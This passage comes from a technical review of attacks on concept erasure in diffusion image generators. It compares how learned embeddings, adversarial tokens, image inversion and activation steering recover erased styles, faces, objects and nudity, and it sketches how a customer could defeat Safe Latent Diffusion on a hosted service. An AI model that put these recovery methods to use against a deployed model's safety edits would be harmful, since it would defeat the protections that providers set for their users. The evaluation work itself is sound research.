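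The formula gives one reason Max is harder. If the direction $\epsilon_S - \epsilon_\varnothing$ stayed the same from step to step, the momentum would gradually double the safety term. In the simplified calculation, the placeholder would need two to three times the effect of the concept's name, compared with 1.87 times for negative prompting. A single embedding may not make the network exaggerate that much. The approximation used in training also leaves out most of the accumulated momentum, and an attacker with more memory might do better.

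Max resists the attack, but it often changes the image and can turn it into something else entirely, because with no warm-up its correction acts while the sampler is still settling the composition. The pictures are still decent, whereas some weight-edited models that resisted the attack drew even unrelated things poorly. In Schramowski and colleagues' user study, 63.6 percent of participants' judgements rated images from Max as at least equal in quality to the original model's. Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much generated images as a group differ from real ones, rose only from 14.43 for the original model to 18.76 for Max.

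### What the attack adds when the weights are intact

These two methods don't remove any knowledge from the network, so recovering a concept can't reveal hidden knowledge. SLD even depends on that knowledge, because the sampler subtracts the network's prediction of the unsafe concept. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against removing all such material from training data. They also warn that someone could reverse the guidance to build a generator of mainly inappropriate images.

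An attacker with the weights also doesn't need an embedding, because they can turn the steering off. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, for a widely used library that runs diffusion models, describes the concept SLD avoids as a property that the user can edit and the four strengths as options to choose from. Leaving out a negative prompt is just as easy. The attack's training target is the unsteered guided prediction for the concept's name, and anyone who can calculate that prediction at every step can generate the image from it directly.

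The attack is useful in practice only where someone else controls the sampling. For example, a company might run the public Stable Diffusion weights with SLD switched on and let customers upload learned embeddings. A customer could fit an embedding on the same weights, with a copy of the steering formula in the objective. Weng and colleagues found that embeddings learned on the original model worked much less well after weight editing, but here the customer and the company use identical weights, so the customer would only have to guess the SLD settings. If the embeddings in the table were fitted to Max, they show that the attack can still work when that guess is wrong. Pham and colleagues did not test an attack on such a service.

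These results also provide a baseline for the weight-editing methods. For the two actors, the attack reached only 72 to 73 percent on the steered models, which had not lost the concepts, compared with 90.9 percent for the original model. The 60.7 percent for ESD and 67.1 percent for Selective Amnesia are therefore closer to full recovery than they look. The attack recovered golf balls in 88.4 and 98.8 percent of images from the steered models, but in only 18.6 percent from UCE. One word embedding is therefore enough to convey a golf ball, and UCE's low rate must be at least partly due to its edit. The comparison is rough because the attack on the steered models used a different objective, which targets the network's own prediction for the name.

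### Later methods that act during sampling

Negative Prompt and SLD each move away from the prediction for one fixed text, which may miss other inputs that produce the concept. In PARSE, Saha and colleagues use the guidance difference $\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing$ to search for those inputs. They compute it in advance for every token in the vocabulary and rank the tokens by how closely their guidance matches that of the target's name. A classifier then checks sample images for each candidate, so that erasing "apple" doesn't also erase "fruit". The search covers only real tokens, so PARSE also needs rounds of textual inversion. It uses guidance only for the search, and its correction acts on the cross-attention values.

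Weng and colleagues propose IRECE, a module that intervenes in sampling, and add it to models whose weights have already been edited. At one early step, it uses the cross-attention maps for the erased concept's name to find where the concept is forming, and replaces that part of the latent with fresh noise. They tested it on inverted latents, starting points calculated backwards from a picture of the concept. With an empty prompt, it reduced the recovery rate from 92.9 to 35.1 percent for ESD, from 94.9 to 54.4 percent for UCE and from 94.4 to 42.2 percent for Receler.

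They report no such test for learned embeddings, and these figures probably don't apply to them. With an empty prompt, nothing guides sampling back toward the concept after the module has replaced the region with noise. A learned embedding would keep guiding sampling toward the concept through the remaining steps, about four fifths of the process.

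## Control experiments on whether the concept is recovered or taught

A learned embedding can bring back an erased face or style, but the attacker starts with pictures of it. Pham and colleagues describe textual inversion as "injecting" a user's concept into the model's vocabulary. When a model trained to forget churches draws one, the church might come from the attacker's photographs rather than from anything the model retained. In that case the attack would work just as well on a model that had lost the concept, so its success would not be evidence about erasure.

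A learned embedding is too small to store the photographs, so it could teach a concept only by combining things the generator has already learned, as it probably did for Gal and colleagues' mugs and teapots. A generator trained without images of churches has still learned to draw stone walls, pointed windows and towers, and the optimiser could find a vector that makes it draw them together.

The same doubt applies to fine-tuning. *Erased or Dormant?* describes a "potential paradox" in which personalisation tools undo erasure. The paper nevertheless treats the return of a concept after brief fine-tuning as a sign that erasure had only suppressed it, and it includes no test on a concept the model had never learned.

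Some of its results look more like teaching than recovery. Across five painters, ESD lowered the average CLIP similarity between the images and a description of the style from 0.219 to 0.093. DreamBooth, a personalisation method that adjusts the weights to fit a few images, then raised it to 0.666. Recovering what the original model had learned would explain a return to about 0.22, but not a score three times as high.

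The paper's other method, which reverses ESD's objective, brought the average back to 0.217. It trains the erased model towards

$$\epsilon_{c^*} + \gamma\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

where $c$ is the name of the target concept, $c^*$ a broader one such as "building" for "church", and $\gamma$ the strength of the push. The paper attributes these predictions to the erased model. But in a model that has met ESD's own training target, the difference in brackets is $-\eta d$, which points away from the concept, so training towards it would strengthen the erasure. The reported recovery makes more sense if the predictions came from the original model, and then the original model taught the concept back.

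### Characters and digits the model had not learned

Pham and colleagues anticipated the objection and ran two experiments to test whether ordinary textual inversion can produce a concept that a model did not learn in training. Both used models with no concepts erased.

Pham and colleagues tested four film characters with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used CLIP to find the images closest to each character in LAION-5B, the collection of web images and captions from which Stable Diffusion's training data came. They found many images of Sonic and Miles Morales, including duplicates, but few of Gwen Stacy and none of Spiderman 2099, which they attribute to his film coming out after the collection was made. They then learned an embedding for each character, and those for Sonic and Miles Morales worked much better than those for the two rare characters.

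This is thin evidence that example images can't easily make up for missing training data. Pham and colleagues show sample pictures but report no scores, and the characters differ in more than how often they occur in the training data. Sonic is a simple blue cartoon animal, while Spiderman 2099 wears a costume with intricate markings, which a single vector would struggle to capture in any case. Spiderman 2099 has also appeared in comics since 1992, so the search may have shown only that the film's version was missing.

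The film characters also differ from most of the concepts in the erasure experiments because their details have to be right. A picture of Spiderman 2099 counts as a success only if it shows the correct costume, whereas the church classifier accepts any church. Textual inversion captures an object's general appearance better than its exact details, so it might fail on an unfamiliar costume but succeed on an unfamiliar type of building. The control fits the experiments on people better, because a face also has to be exactly right. If textual inversion can't reproduce a specific character that the model has hardly seen, it is less likely to have taught five erased models the face of Brad Pitt.

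The other experiment uses a single concept, the digit 0. Pham and colleagues trained two diffusion models from scratch on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, one on all the digits and the other on all but the zeros. Textual inversion reproduced the 0 less well on the model trained without zeros. Only the training data differed between the models, so this is a cleaner comparison than the one with film characters.

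This control is also very small. A model trained on handwritten digits has learned far less that an optimiser could combine than a model trained on much of the open web, so the experiment may understate what an optimiser could assemble in Stable Diffusion. But a 0 is a closed loop, and 6, 8 and 9 contain closed loops, so the training data still included shapes similar to the missing digit. The paper again shows only sample images. A digit classifier would have given a recovery rate, and Heng and Soh used one to test whether their small generator had forgotten the 0.

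Textual inversion did worse in both experiments, but it didn't fail every time. Pham and colleagues also point out that if it could invent entirely new concepts, filtering the training data would not reliably prevent harmful or copyrighted images either. Where a picture comes from matters a great deal to anyone who claims that a method did or didn't remove a concept from the weights, but little to a developer who only wants to know whether an attacker can get that picture out of a model.

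### Embeddings moved back to the original model

Pham and colleagues also took embeddings learned on an erased model and used them in the original one. In their example, the original model produced Van Gogh's style too. They see this as further evidence that erasure only moves a concept to other embeddings.

The test is a good check against one alternative explanation, that the edit distorted the network in a way the optimiser could exploit. The learned vector would then produce the concept only in the edited model, like the input in the matrix example that restored the old output only because of the edit. The Van Gogh embedding evidently did not depend on such a distortion.

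The embedding's transfer between the original and the erased model is weak evidence against teaching, however, because the two models share a text encoder and most of what they learned. A vector that combines swirling brushstrokes with strong blues and yellows would produce similar paintings in both, even if the erased model no longer had a representation of Van Gogh's style as such. An embedding of somebody's mug would presumably transfer just as well, even though neither model had learned that mug.

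Transfer works less well in the opposite direction. Embeddings that Weng and colleagues learned on the original model recovered objects from UCE and ESD much less often than embeddings learned on those erased models. This asymmetry fits the idea that erasure stops some inputs from producing the concept but leaves others working. An embedding learned on the original model may be one that erasure disables, whereas a successful embedding learned on the erased model is necessarily one that works after erasure. If erasure created few new working inputs, that embedding will usually have worked on the original model too.

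### Faces that do not transfer

Nguyen and colleagues found embeddings that worked only in the edited model. Their defence, SuMa, adds a second loss to the training loss of Ablating Concepts. The added loss changes how the cross-attention layers respond to a whole subspace of embeddings for the target concept. In a supplementary experiment, they trained models with this subspace loss alone and ran concept inversion on them.

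The attack recovered three celebrities in 57 to 73 percent of images and Van Gogh's style in 76 percent. For six other concepts, including English springers, golf balls and Mickey Mouse, the rates were between 29 and 47 percent. Nguyen and colleagues then tested some of these embeddings in the original model. The embeddings for David Beckham and Elon Musk produced images of the two men in the edited models but not in the original, although the original draws both well when a prompt names them. An embedding for an English springer worked in both models. Nguyen and colleagues report the failure only for people, and they support it with sample images instead of transfer rates.

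They think textual inversion collects what a model still holds about concepts closely related to the target and reconstructs the target from it. When the target is a person, they suggest, the resulting embedding depends more on the particular edited model. They think repeated rounds of erasing and relearning work as a defence because each round uncovers more of the concepts an attacker could use to rebuild the target.

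If Nguyen and colleagues are right, the optimiser may have put together a convincing likeness of Beckham from similar faces that the edited model kept, so the return of his face doesn't show that the model had kept it intact. This explanation is close to the objection that the example images teach the concept, but it emphasises the knowledge left in the weights. They offer it as an opinion and did not test it.

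Other explanations also fit the results. An edit that changes which inputs produce a face can create new inputs that produce it only after the edit. This doesn't require the model to reconstruct the face from other people. Faces also leave less room for error. If an embedding produces a slightly different dog in the original model, the dog is still an English springer, but a slightly different man is no longer Beckham. The embeddings for dogs may have shifted just as much as those for people without anyone noticing.

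The failure to transfer also counts against a simple version of the teaching objection. If training on the example photographs had put a general description of Beckham into the vector, the vector should also have worked in the original model, which has the same text encoder and can draw him. The vector's contents therefore depended on the edited weights. This result doesn't contradict Pham and colleagues' transfer test, which involved a painting style and different erasure methods, but it shows that their finding doesn't extend to every edit and every kind of concept.

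### Restoring what the examples did not show

Leaving part of the concept out of the examples is one way to separate what the model's weights contribute from what the examples contribute. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues, 2025) did this for nudity. Its recovery method, MemoRa, calculates latents from a few images of the erased concept, interpolates between them to generate more images, and then trains a LoRA adapter (a small set of additional weights) on the enlarged collection.

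They restored ESD and UCE models with images of only men or only women, and then generated 100 images of the other sex. NudeNet's counts of exposed breasts or chests were as follows:

| Erased model | Example images | Images tested | Before recovery | After recovery | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Men | Women | 39 | 158 | 158 |
| UCE | Men | Women | 95 | 167 | 158 |
| ESD | Women | Men | 22 | 117 | 90 |
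| UCE | Women | Men | 30 | 75 | 90 |

Images of men can't supply the anatomy of women, so the increase must draw on what the weights already contained. Polowczyk and colleagues conclude that the method recovers knowledge the model already had and doesn't just fit the model to the training images. Among these controls, this is the most direct evidence that erasure can leave a concept in place. But it comes from fine-tuning an adapter, which has many more adjustable numbers than a word embedding. Erasure had also removed the concept only partly, least of all in UCE, whose count for women was still 95 before recovery.

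A similar test would be possible for concept inversion. An attacker could learn an embedding only from photographs of church exteriors, then check whether the erased model draws pews and altars when prompted for the inside of a church. An embedding that just combined towers and stone walls would be unlikely to produce that furniture.

Differences between erased models provide another clue. Polowczyk and colleagues measure recovery as a share of what erasure had taken away:

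$$\text{KRS} = \frac{\text{rate after recovery} - \text{rate before recovery}}{\text{rate of the original model} - \text{rate before recovery}}$$

For nudity, this Knowledge Recovery Score was 60 percent for ESD and only 18 percent for AdvUnlearn, an erasure method that trains against adversarial prompts. Neither model was badly damaged, as their Fréchet Inception Distances of 18.06 and 19.24 were close to the original model's 17.02. If the adapter had mostly learned nudity from the example images, the two scores should have been closer. But AdvUnlearn changes the text encoder, while MemoRa's adapter changes the denoising network, so the edited encoder may still have kept prompts from producing nudity even if the adapter worked.

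### Pictures from a network with random weights

Attacks that search for a starting latent have a more serious version of the same problem. *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied image inversion to a denoising network with random weights, which has learned no concepts. Image inversion works backwards from a picture, with an empty prompt, to a latent from which the model should generate that picture again. Standard inversion still "recovered" Van Gogh's style in 48 percent of 50 attempts and Taylor Swift's face in 86 percent. TINA, a more accurate version of the procedure, raised these rates to 60 and 88 percent.

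A simplified case shows how this can happen. Each step of inversion rescales the latent and adds a multiple of the network's noise prediction. If that prediction were zero at every step, only the rescaling would remain, and the procedure would end at

$$z_T = a_T z$$

where $z$ is the latent of the original picture and $a_T$ is the small weight that the image has at the last, noisiest step. The supposed noise would be a faint copy of the picture. Sampling would reverse the rescaling and return the picture exactly, with no contribution from the network. A random network's predictions aren't zero, but Xiang and colleagues observed the same symptom, a collapse in the size of the latent.

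They use this symptom to detect false recoveries. When a latent contains a normal mixture of image and noise, the expected value of its squared length is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z_t\|^2 = a_t^2\,\|z\|^2 + s_t^2 D$$

where $s_t$ is the weight of the noise and $D$ is the number of entries in the latent. Near the last step nearly all of this comes from the noise, which the faint copy lacks. TINA+ penalises the search when the squared length falls more than ten standard deviations below the expected value. It also skips the earliest part of the inversion and starts from a latent to which it has added ordinary random noise. The new starting point alone reduced false recoveries on the random network to 28 percent for Van Gogh and 60 percent for Swift. Together with the penalty, it reduced both to zero.

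Xiang and colleagues ran this check only for image inversion, and the mechanism they found does not apply to learned embeddings. Concept inversion generates each picture from fresh random noise, so the starting latent contains no copy of an example. Only the embedding carries information from the examples, and a random network would turn it into predictions unrelated to any picture. Concept inversion would therefore almost certainly fail on such a network.

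If concept inversion failed on a random network, that would reveal little, because a random network can't draw anything. Image inversion needs a random network as a control because it can succeed without any knowledge in the weights. Concept inversion needs a working generator, so the informative control is one that draws everything else well but has never learned the target concept.

### A large model trained without the concept

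The controls rule out different things, and each leaves a gap:

| Control | What it makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Common and rare film characters | Examples alone can teach any specific character equally well | Whether they can teach a broad class, such as churches |
| Digit models with and without 0 | Differences between concepts explain the weaker results | The size of the effect in a large, varied model |
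| Van Gogh embedding in the original model | The embedding exploits a distortion caused by the edit | Whether the style came from the weights or the examples |
| Face embeddings that fail to transfer | The embedding is a general description of the person | Whether the model kept the face or rebuilt it from others |
| Nudity restored from images of one sex | The examples supplied everything that returned | Whether one word embedding could do the same |
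| Image inversion on a random network | Unconstrained image inversion is reliable evidence of knowledge in the weights | How often learned embeddings give false recoveries |

Pham and colleagues' digit experiment is a small version of the control that would fill most of these gaps. The full-size control would use two large generators with the same architecture, training schedule and training images, except that one generator's training set would contain no pictures of the target concept. A developer would erase the concept from the generator that had learned it. An attacker would then run concept inversion on both generators with the same example images, number of steps and random seeds.

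Let $r_E$ be the recovery rate on the erased model, $r_N$ the rate on the model that never learned the concept, and $r_O$ the rate for the original model. A rough estimate of how much of the original ability survived erasure is

$$\frac{r_E - r_N}{r_O - r_N}$$

This has the same form as the Knowledge Recovery Score, but that score subtracts the erased model's rate before the attack, so it counts everything the attack adds as recovered knowledge. Subtracting $r_N$ instead removes what an attacker could have obtained from a model without the concept.

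The choice of baseline can change the conclusion considerably. The rates for objects are 60.1 percent for ESD and 77.9 percent for the original model. If the attack reached 10 percent on a model that had never learned the objects, the estimate would be 74 percent, and ESD would have left most of the ability in place. If the attack reached 50 percent on that model, the estimate would be 36 percent, and most of the apparent recovery would come from the examples. Pham and colleagues' controls suggest that the baseline is lower than the rate for well-known concepts, but without recovery rates they don't show its value.

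Training a large generator from scratch is expensive, but removing several unrelated concepts from the data at once would let one retrained model serve as the control for all of them. A cheaper design would repeat the film-character test with many more subjects, pairing things that appeared after the training data was collected with familiar things of the same kind and scoring the results with a classifier. Stable Diffusion 2.0 is a poor control for nudity because it could still draw nudity after its developers had filtered the training data.

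Retraining also wouldn't guarantee a model free of the concept. Many street scenes have churches in the background, and a filter would miss some of them. The retrained denoising network would still receive text embeddings from CLIP's encoder, which was trained on its own data. Both problems would tend to raise $r_N$, so the comparison would probably underestimate how much of the concept an erased model had kept.

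## The same erased models under several probes

Searching one erased model with several different probes and checking whether their results agree takes less compute than training a second large generator without the target concept. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* reports such a comparison for seven erasure methods. Its team includes Gandikota, who led the work on ESD and UCE, and Pham, who led the work on concept inversion.

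### Avoidance and destruction

When a prompt names the erased concept, most erased models draw a clean picture of something else. The team points out that this proves little, because an ordinary model also draws a coherent picture when the prompt is a meaningless string of letters. They propose two accounts of what erasure might do to a model. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit changes how the model responds to the concept's name but leaves its knowledge of the concept in place. In destruction-based removal, guidance still works, but the model becomes unlikely to produce pictures of the concept.

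The distinction resembles the one Pham and colleagues drew earlier between making the concept's images less probable for certain inputs and making them less probable for all inputs.

If a model only avoids a concept, some other input should bring it back, and unrelated concepts should be little affected. If the edit has destroyed the concept, no input should work well, but similar concepts will probably be damaged too. The pictures drawn in place of the concept should also differ between the two cases. When the concept is destroyed, guidance still points towards the old pictures, so the sampler should settle on the nearest probable picture and draw much the same thing each time.

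The seven methods are UCE, RECE, the two versions of ESD, Task Vector, STEREO and gradient ascent. Task Vector fine-tunes a copy of the model on the concept and then moves the weights the opposite way. STEREO trains against adversarial inputs. For gradient ascent, the team generated 500 pictures of the concept and trained the model for 60 steps (10 for two of the objects) to raise the denoising loss on those pictures, whereas ordinary training lowers it.

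### Recovery rates and damage

The team erased ten objects and three painting styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. The recognition rates below cover only the objects. They learned each concept's embedding from 100 images in 3,000 steps. They also ran UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches for typed tokens that lower the erased model's denoising error on pictures of the concept. It is roughly concept inversion restricted to real tokens, and they ran each search for 40 steps. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on images of unerased concepts. All figures are percentages.

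| Method | Concept's name | Learned embedding | UnlearnDiffAtk | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 52.8 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 52.2 |

The seven methods' rates are within five points of each other when only the concept's name is used, but span 70 points with learned embeddings. RECE's result fits the algebra of its edit, which normally leaves a vector that exactly restores the concept. Its extra rounds of erasing made typed attacks much less effective but lowered the rate for learned embeddings by only 13 points compared with UCE.

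The last column measures the damage done by each erasure method, which the 2023 experiments did not report. Pham and colleagues had suspected that models resist the attack because erasure has damaged them generally, and the three most resistant methods did do the most damage. The original model draws a recognisable object in about 78 percent of cases, and STEREO and gradient ascent reduce that rate by roughly a third for objects that were not meant to be erased. But general damage can't be the whole explanation. If the damage were spread evenly over all objects, the attack would still have recovered the target in around half of the images, but after gradient ascent it did so in 0.6 percent.

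ESD-u doesn't follow this trade-off. The attack recovered erased concepts from ESD-u half as often as from ESD-x, although the two models drew unrelated objects about equally well. So, at least for objects, training the layers outside cross-attention seems to remove more of a concept without visibly doing more harm to unrelated ones.

For Task Vector and gradient ascent, typed tokens recovered the erased concepts more often than learned embeddings did. This can happen because UnlearnDiffAtk sets several tokens and searches again for each test prompt, while a learned embedding is a single vector used for every image. The rates are low in both cases, but a developer who tested only with learned embeddings would have slightly overestimated how well gradient ascent erases concepts.

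The team also looked at what the models drew in place of the concept. They increased the strength of each edit in steps, generated 25 images per concept at each strength, and used CLIP to measure how far the images moved from the original model's. Gradient ascent and Task Vector moved the images steadily away and often settled on one substitute. With ESD, the movement levelled off, and the images became as varied as those the model draws without a prompt. Both patterns fit the predictions, although the team acknowledges that a model that only avoids a concept can sometimes draw a consistent substitute too.

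### Half-made images, holes and added noise

The remaining probes don't search for a text input. In the first, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps on a prompt for the concept, and the erased model finishes the picture. In the second, the team cuts a square out of the middle of a picture of the concept and the erased model fills it in. The third adds extra random noise after every denoising step:

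$$\tilde{z}_{t-1} = (\tilde{z}_t - \alpha_t\,\epsilon_\theta) + \eta\,\epsilon$$

The bracket is the ordinary denoising step, in which $\alpha_t$ scales the predicted noise, and $\eta$ sets how much fresh noise $\epsilon$ is added back. An edit may have blocked only the usual denoising path to the concept, so the added noise could let the model reach it by another path. The table shows how often the classifier recognised the target object.

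| Method | Finished after 5 steps | Finished after 10 steps | Hole filled in | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 42.7 | 62.1 | 69.1 | 21.9 |
| ESD-x | 37.8 | 54.8 | 69.1 | 30.7 |
| RECE | 36.5 | 45.4 | 68.2 | 13.0 |
| ESD-u | 32.5 | 36.9 | 68.5 | 27.7 |
| STEREO | 3.2 | 21.2 | 63.8 | 1.1 |
| Task Vector | 2.4 | 6.1 | 66.8 | 11.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.1 | 3.2 | 61.7 | 2.7 |

Learned embeddings recovered erased objects from STEREO in 6.3 percent of images. When the original model ran the first ten steps and STEREO ran the rest, the objects appeared in 21.2 percent. ESD-u's rate rose slightly, from 31.8 to 36.9 percent.

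A half-made image already contains the concept, though. The golf balls that survived Safe Latent Diffusion's ten-step warm-up suggest that ten steps are enough to fix the main shapes, and a model that had never learned churches might still turn a blurred outline with a tower into a church. Comparing the methods is more informative than any single rate, because all seven models started from the same kind of half-made image. The gradient ascent model turned it into the target concept in 3.2 percent of cases and the UCE model in 62.1 percent, so the outline alone doesn't determine the result, and the weights that UCE leaves unchanged must contribute a good deal.

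The rates for filled holes are almost uninformative because the classifier judged the whole image, and the square covers only 19 percent of it. Most of the image still showed the original object. The team also scored the inside of the square with CLIP. The original model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, Task Vector 25.9, gradient ascent 24.8, ESD-u 23.9 and STEREO 22.7. On this measure ESD-u left less of the concept than gradient ascent did, the reverse of their order under every other probe in the two tables. In the most striking example, a Task Vector model that had lost Van Gogh's style and resisted learned embeddings filled the hole in *The Starry Night* with a recognisable piece of the painting, though the swirls around the hole would help any model that is good at continuing a texture.

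For the noise probe, the team generated 24 images per prompt at different noise settings and let CLIP choose the one closest to the concept. That selection raises the rate even if the noise does nothing. If one ordinary image in a hundred shows the object, the best of 24 independent images will show it with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{24} \approx 0.21$$

ESD and UCE produced the object in 1.0 to 4.4 percent of images when the prompt named it, so extra attempts alone could account for rates of 22 to 31 percent. The failures are probably concentrated in a few objects, which would make extra attempts less effective. A comparison with 24 ordinary images, using the same selection, would settle this. Shi and colleagues later ran the noise probe with a single attempt per prompt, on other concepts and six erasure methods, and it produced the concept in 4 percent of images on average.

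The noise probe does succeed in individual cases. With the same prompt and random seed, it brought back a church from a gradient ascent model and a STEREO model after both searches for a text input had failed. The team rightly concludes that learned embeddings are still the strongest of these probes on average, but recommends using several because the exceptions aren't predictable.

### Different scores for the same method

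In the 2023 experiments, Pham and colleagues recovered objects from ESD in 60.1 percent of images and from UCE in 59.4 percent. They attacked ESD-u models for objects, so the newer figure to compare is 31.8 percent for ESD-u, not 65.9 percent for ESD-x. The attack's newer recovery rate is about half the 2023 rate for ESD and 12 points higher for UCE.

Replacing gas pumps with airliners, the only change to the ten objects, doesn't explain this. Even if the attack had failed on every airliner, the 2023 rates for the other nine objects would put ESD at 52.7 percent. If it had succeeded on every airliner, those rates would put UCE at only 62.1 percent, well short of 71.2. The classifier also seems about as strict as before, since it recognised the original model's objects in 78.0 percent of images, compared with 77.9 percent in 2023.

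The newer ESD models had 200 erasure training updates, whereas ESD's developers used 1,000. Shorter training should leave more of the concept in the model, so the lower recovery rate is harder to explain unless the learning rate more than made up for the fewer updates.

The attacks also differed. Pham and colleagues used 30 images and 1,000 steps for an object, a third as many of each as the newer attack. The newer attack had a learning rate of 0.0005, while Xiang and colleagues used 0.005 when they reran the 2023 protocol. With the usual optimisers, each number in the embedding changes by roughly the learning rate at each step, so it could move about 1.5 in total in the newer attack and about 5 in the older one. The smaller range may be enough for UCE, where a slightly altered vector undoes the edit, but too small for ESD-u if the embeddings that recover the concept lie further away. No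 one has tested this explanation. It would also have to account for the results of Weng and colleagues, who used the same small learning rate for only 1,500 steps and recovered objects from ESD in 91.1 percent of images.

Their score is so high partly because they counted objects with GroundingDINO, a detector that looks for anything matching a given word, and used broad classes such as "dog" and "ship". If a prompt for an English springer produced some other breed of dog, their test would count it as a success, while the 2023 test would not. Ordinary prompts also produced the erased object far more often in their ESD images than in the 2023 ones. To put the studies on one scale, the last column below shows the amount the attack restored divided by the amount erasure had removed, as in the Knowledge Recovery Score of Polowczyk and colleagues.

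| Test | Original model | Concept's name | Learned embedding | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u, 2023 attack | 77.9 | 0.2 | 60.1 | 77 |
| ESD-u, seven-method comparison | 78.0 | 1.0 | 31.8 | 40 |
| ESD, broad classes | 96.1 | 26.5 | 91.1 | 93 |
| UCE, 2023 attack | 77.9 | 2.9 | 59.4 | 75 |
| UCE, seven-method comparison | 78.0 | 4.4 | 71.2 | 91 |
| UCE, broad classes | 96.1 | 18.5 | 90.4 | 93 |

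After rescaling, the results for UCE are closer together, and they all show most of the lost ability coming back. For ESD, the share recovered still ranges from 40 to 93 percent. A single recovery rate for ESD therefore applies only to one edit, one search and one detector, and a method that beats ESD by 20 points in one paper may have beaten only that paper's version of ESD.

Recovery rates within one study show a similar spread across classes, which averages hide. Weng and colleagues' embeddings recovered dogs from Receler in 92.0 percent of images and trucks in 90.0 percent, but horses in 22.7 percent and birds in 18.0 percent. They also moved embeddings learned on the original model to UCE, which doesn't require access to the erased weights. These embeddings produced cars in 92.0 percent of images but airplanes in only 7.3 percent, while simply naming airplanes in the prompt produced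 them in 36.0 percent.

Xiang and colleagues' rerun of the attack differed from the 2023 results in two more cases. In one, they recovered the fish (tench) from ESD in 40.0 percent of 50 images, compared with 59.7 percent for Pham and colleagues. A sample of 50 can easily be off by 7 points, but an error of 20 points, about the size of this gap, would be unusual.

The gap for Van Gogh's style is much wider. Participants in 2023 rated the recovered paintings as convincing, but a classifier trained to tell artists apart found the style in only 8.0 percent of Xiang and colleagues' images from ESD, and in 4.0 to 44.0 percent across eight methods. The team reports that the embedding often produced portraits of Van Gogh instead of paintings in his style. They learned the embedding from six images that the original model generated from one short description. If several of those were self-portraits,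 the examples shared his face as well as his style, and the low score reflects the examples more than the erased model.

The rerun also shows differences between attacks that earlier tests had grouped together. On AdvUnlearn, which trains against adversarial prompts, UnlearnDiffAtk reached 23.2 percent for nudity and 2.0 percent for Van Gogh's style, while learned embeddings reached 76.8 and 44.0 percent. One score per method is also not enough, because the same attack can give very different results for different concepts. Learned embeddings recovered nudity from SalUn, which retrains the weights that matter most for the concept, in 2.8 percent of images and the tench in 58.0 percent.

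### Starting from a picture of the concept

Xiang and colleagues developed TINA, their more accurate form of image inversion, to find out what remains when the text plays no part at all. An exact backward step has to satisfy

$$z_t = C_1(t)\,z_{t-1} + C_2(t)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants from the noise schedule. The unknown $z_t$ appears on both sides. Standard inversion gets around this by using the network's prediction for the previous latent, and the small errors add up over 50 steps. TINA starts from that estimate and adjusts $z_t$ in 25 optimisation steps until the two sides nearly agree. On tench erased with ESD, standard inversion guided by text succeeded in 30 percent of cases, TINA with too few optimisation steps in 46 percent, and the full procedure in 70 percent.

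The later version, TINA+, adds the safeguards that stopped it from "recovering" concepts from a network with random weights. Its results on STEREO are far above those of the attacks that go through the text encoder:

| Target erased with STEREO | UnlearnDiffAtk | Learned embedding | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 25.4 | 16.9 | 97.5 |
| Van Gogh's style | 0.0 | 4.0 | 46.0 |
| Tench | 2.0 | 2.0 | 66.0 |
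| Taylor Swift | 0.0 | not tested | 94.0 |
| Elon Musk | 0.0 | not tested | 46.0 |
| Adam Lambert | 0.0 | not tested | 64.0 |

Xiang and colleagues conclude that erasure cuts the connection between text and image but leaves the visual knowledge in the model. The table supports this less strongly than it seems to. TINA+ succeeds when the erased model reproduces the attacker's starting image, and image-editing tools rely on diffusion models doing this with photographs of almost anything. The test on a random network shows that recovery needs a trained generator, but a trained generator might still reproduce an unfamiliar subject from a latent with 16,384 numbers.

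Across eight erasure methods, TINA+ recovered the tench in 64 to 82 percent of cases. Weng and colleagues' simpler inversion reproduced objects erased by ESD, UCE and Receler in 93 to 95 percent of cases. Learned embeddings varied more, recovering the tench in 0 to 58 percent of cases across five methods. If a probe gives nearly all erased models similar scores, it may be detecting knowledge that nearly all of them keep, or it may mostly measure how well a diffusion model can redraw a given picture. Running TINA+ on the original model with subjects that postdate its training data would help distinguish these two explanations.

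Against STEREO, TINA+ did worst on Van Gogh's style and Elon Musk. It recovered each in 46 percent of cases, compared with 60 percent for the style and 98 percent for Musk against ESD. Xiang and colleagues examined cases where the earlier version of the attack failed to recover the style, and the model had reproduced the composition but lost the brushwork. That is what one would expect if the erasure method had removed some of the style itself, and it is better evidence about STEREO than the high recovery rates for objects.

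### Adding directions from the original model

Shi and colleagues change the network's internal signals and leave both the prompt and the weights alone. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the activations at one point in a larger network as a combination of a few features from a long list. Their procedure has four main steps:

1. They generate images from pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a cat and a dog in the same scene, with the original and the erased model.
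2. They train sparse autoencoders on the original model's activations at three of 38 possible points in the denoising network.
3. At each point they pick ten features that respond strongly to the concept in the original model and weakly in the erased one.
4. They add the original model's values for these 30 features to the erased model's activations at every denoising step, and test the result on scenes they had not used before.

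The last step amounts to adding one fixed vector at each point:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\sigma \odot (W_d\,\pi)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $\pi$ holds the original model's values for the chosen features, $W_d$ turns features back into activations, $\sigma$ restores the scale, $\alpha$ sets the strength, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The control adds the same values on randomly chosen features.

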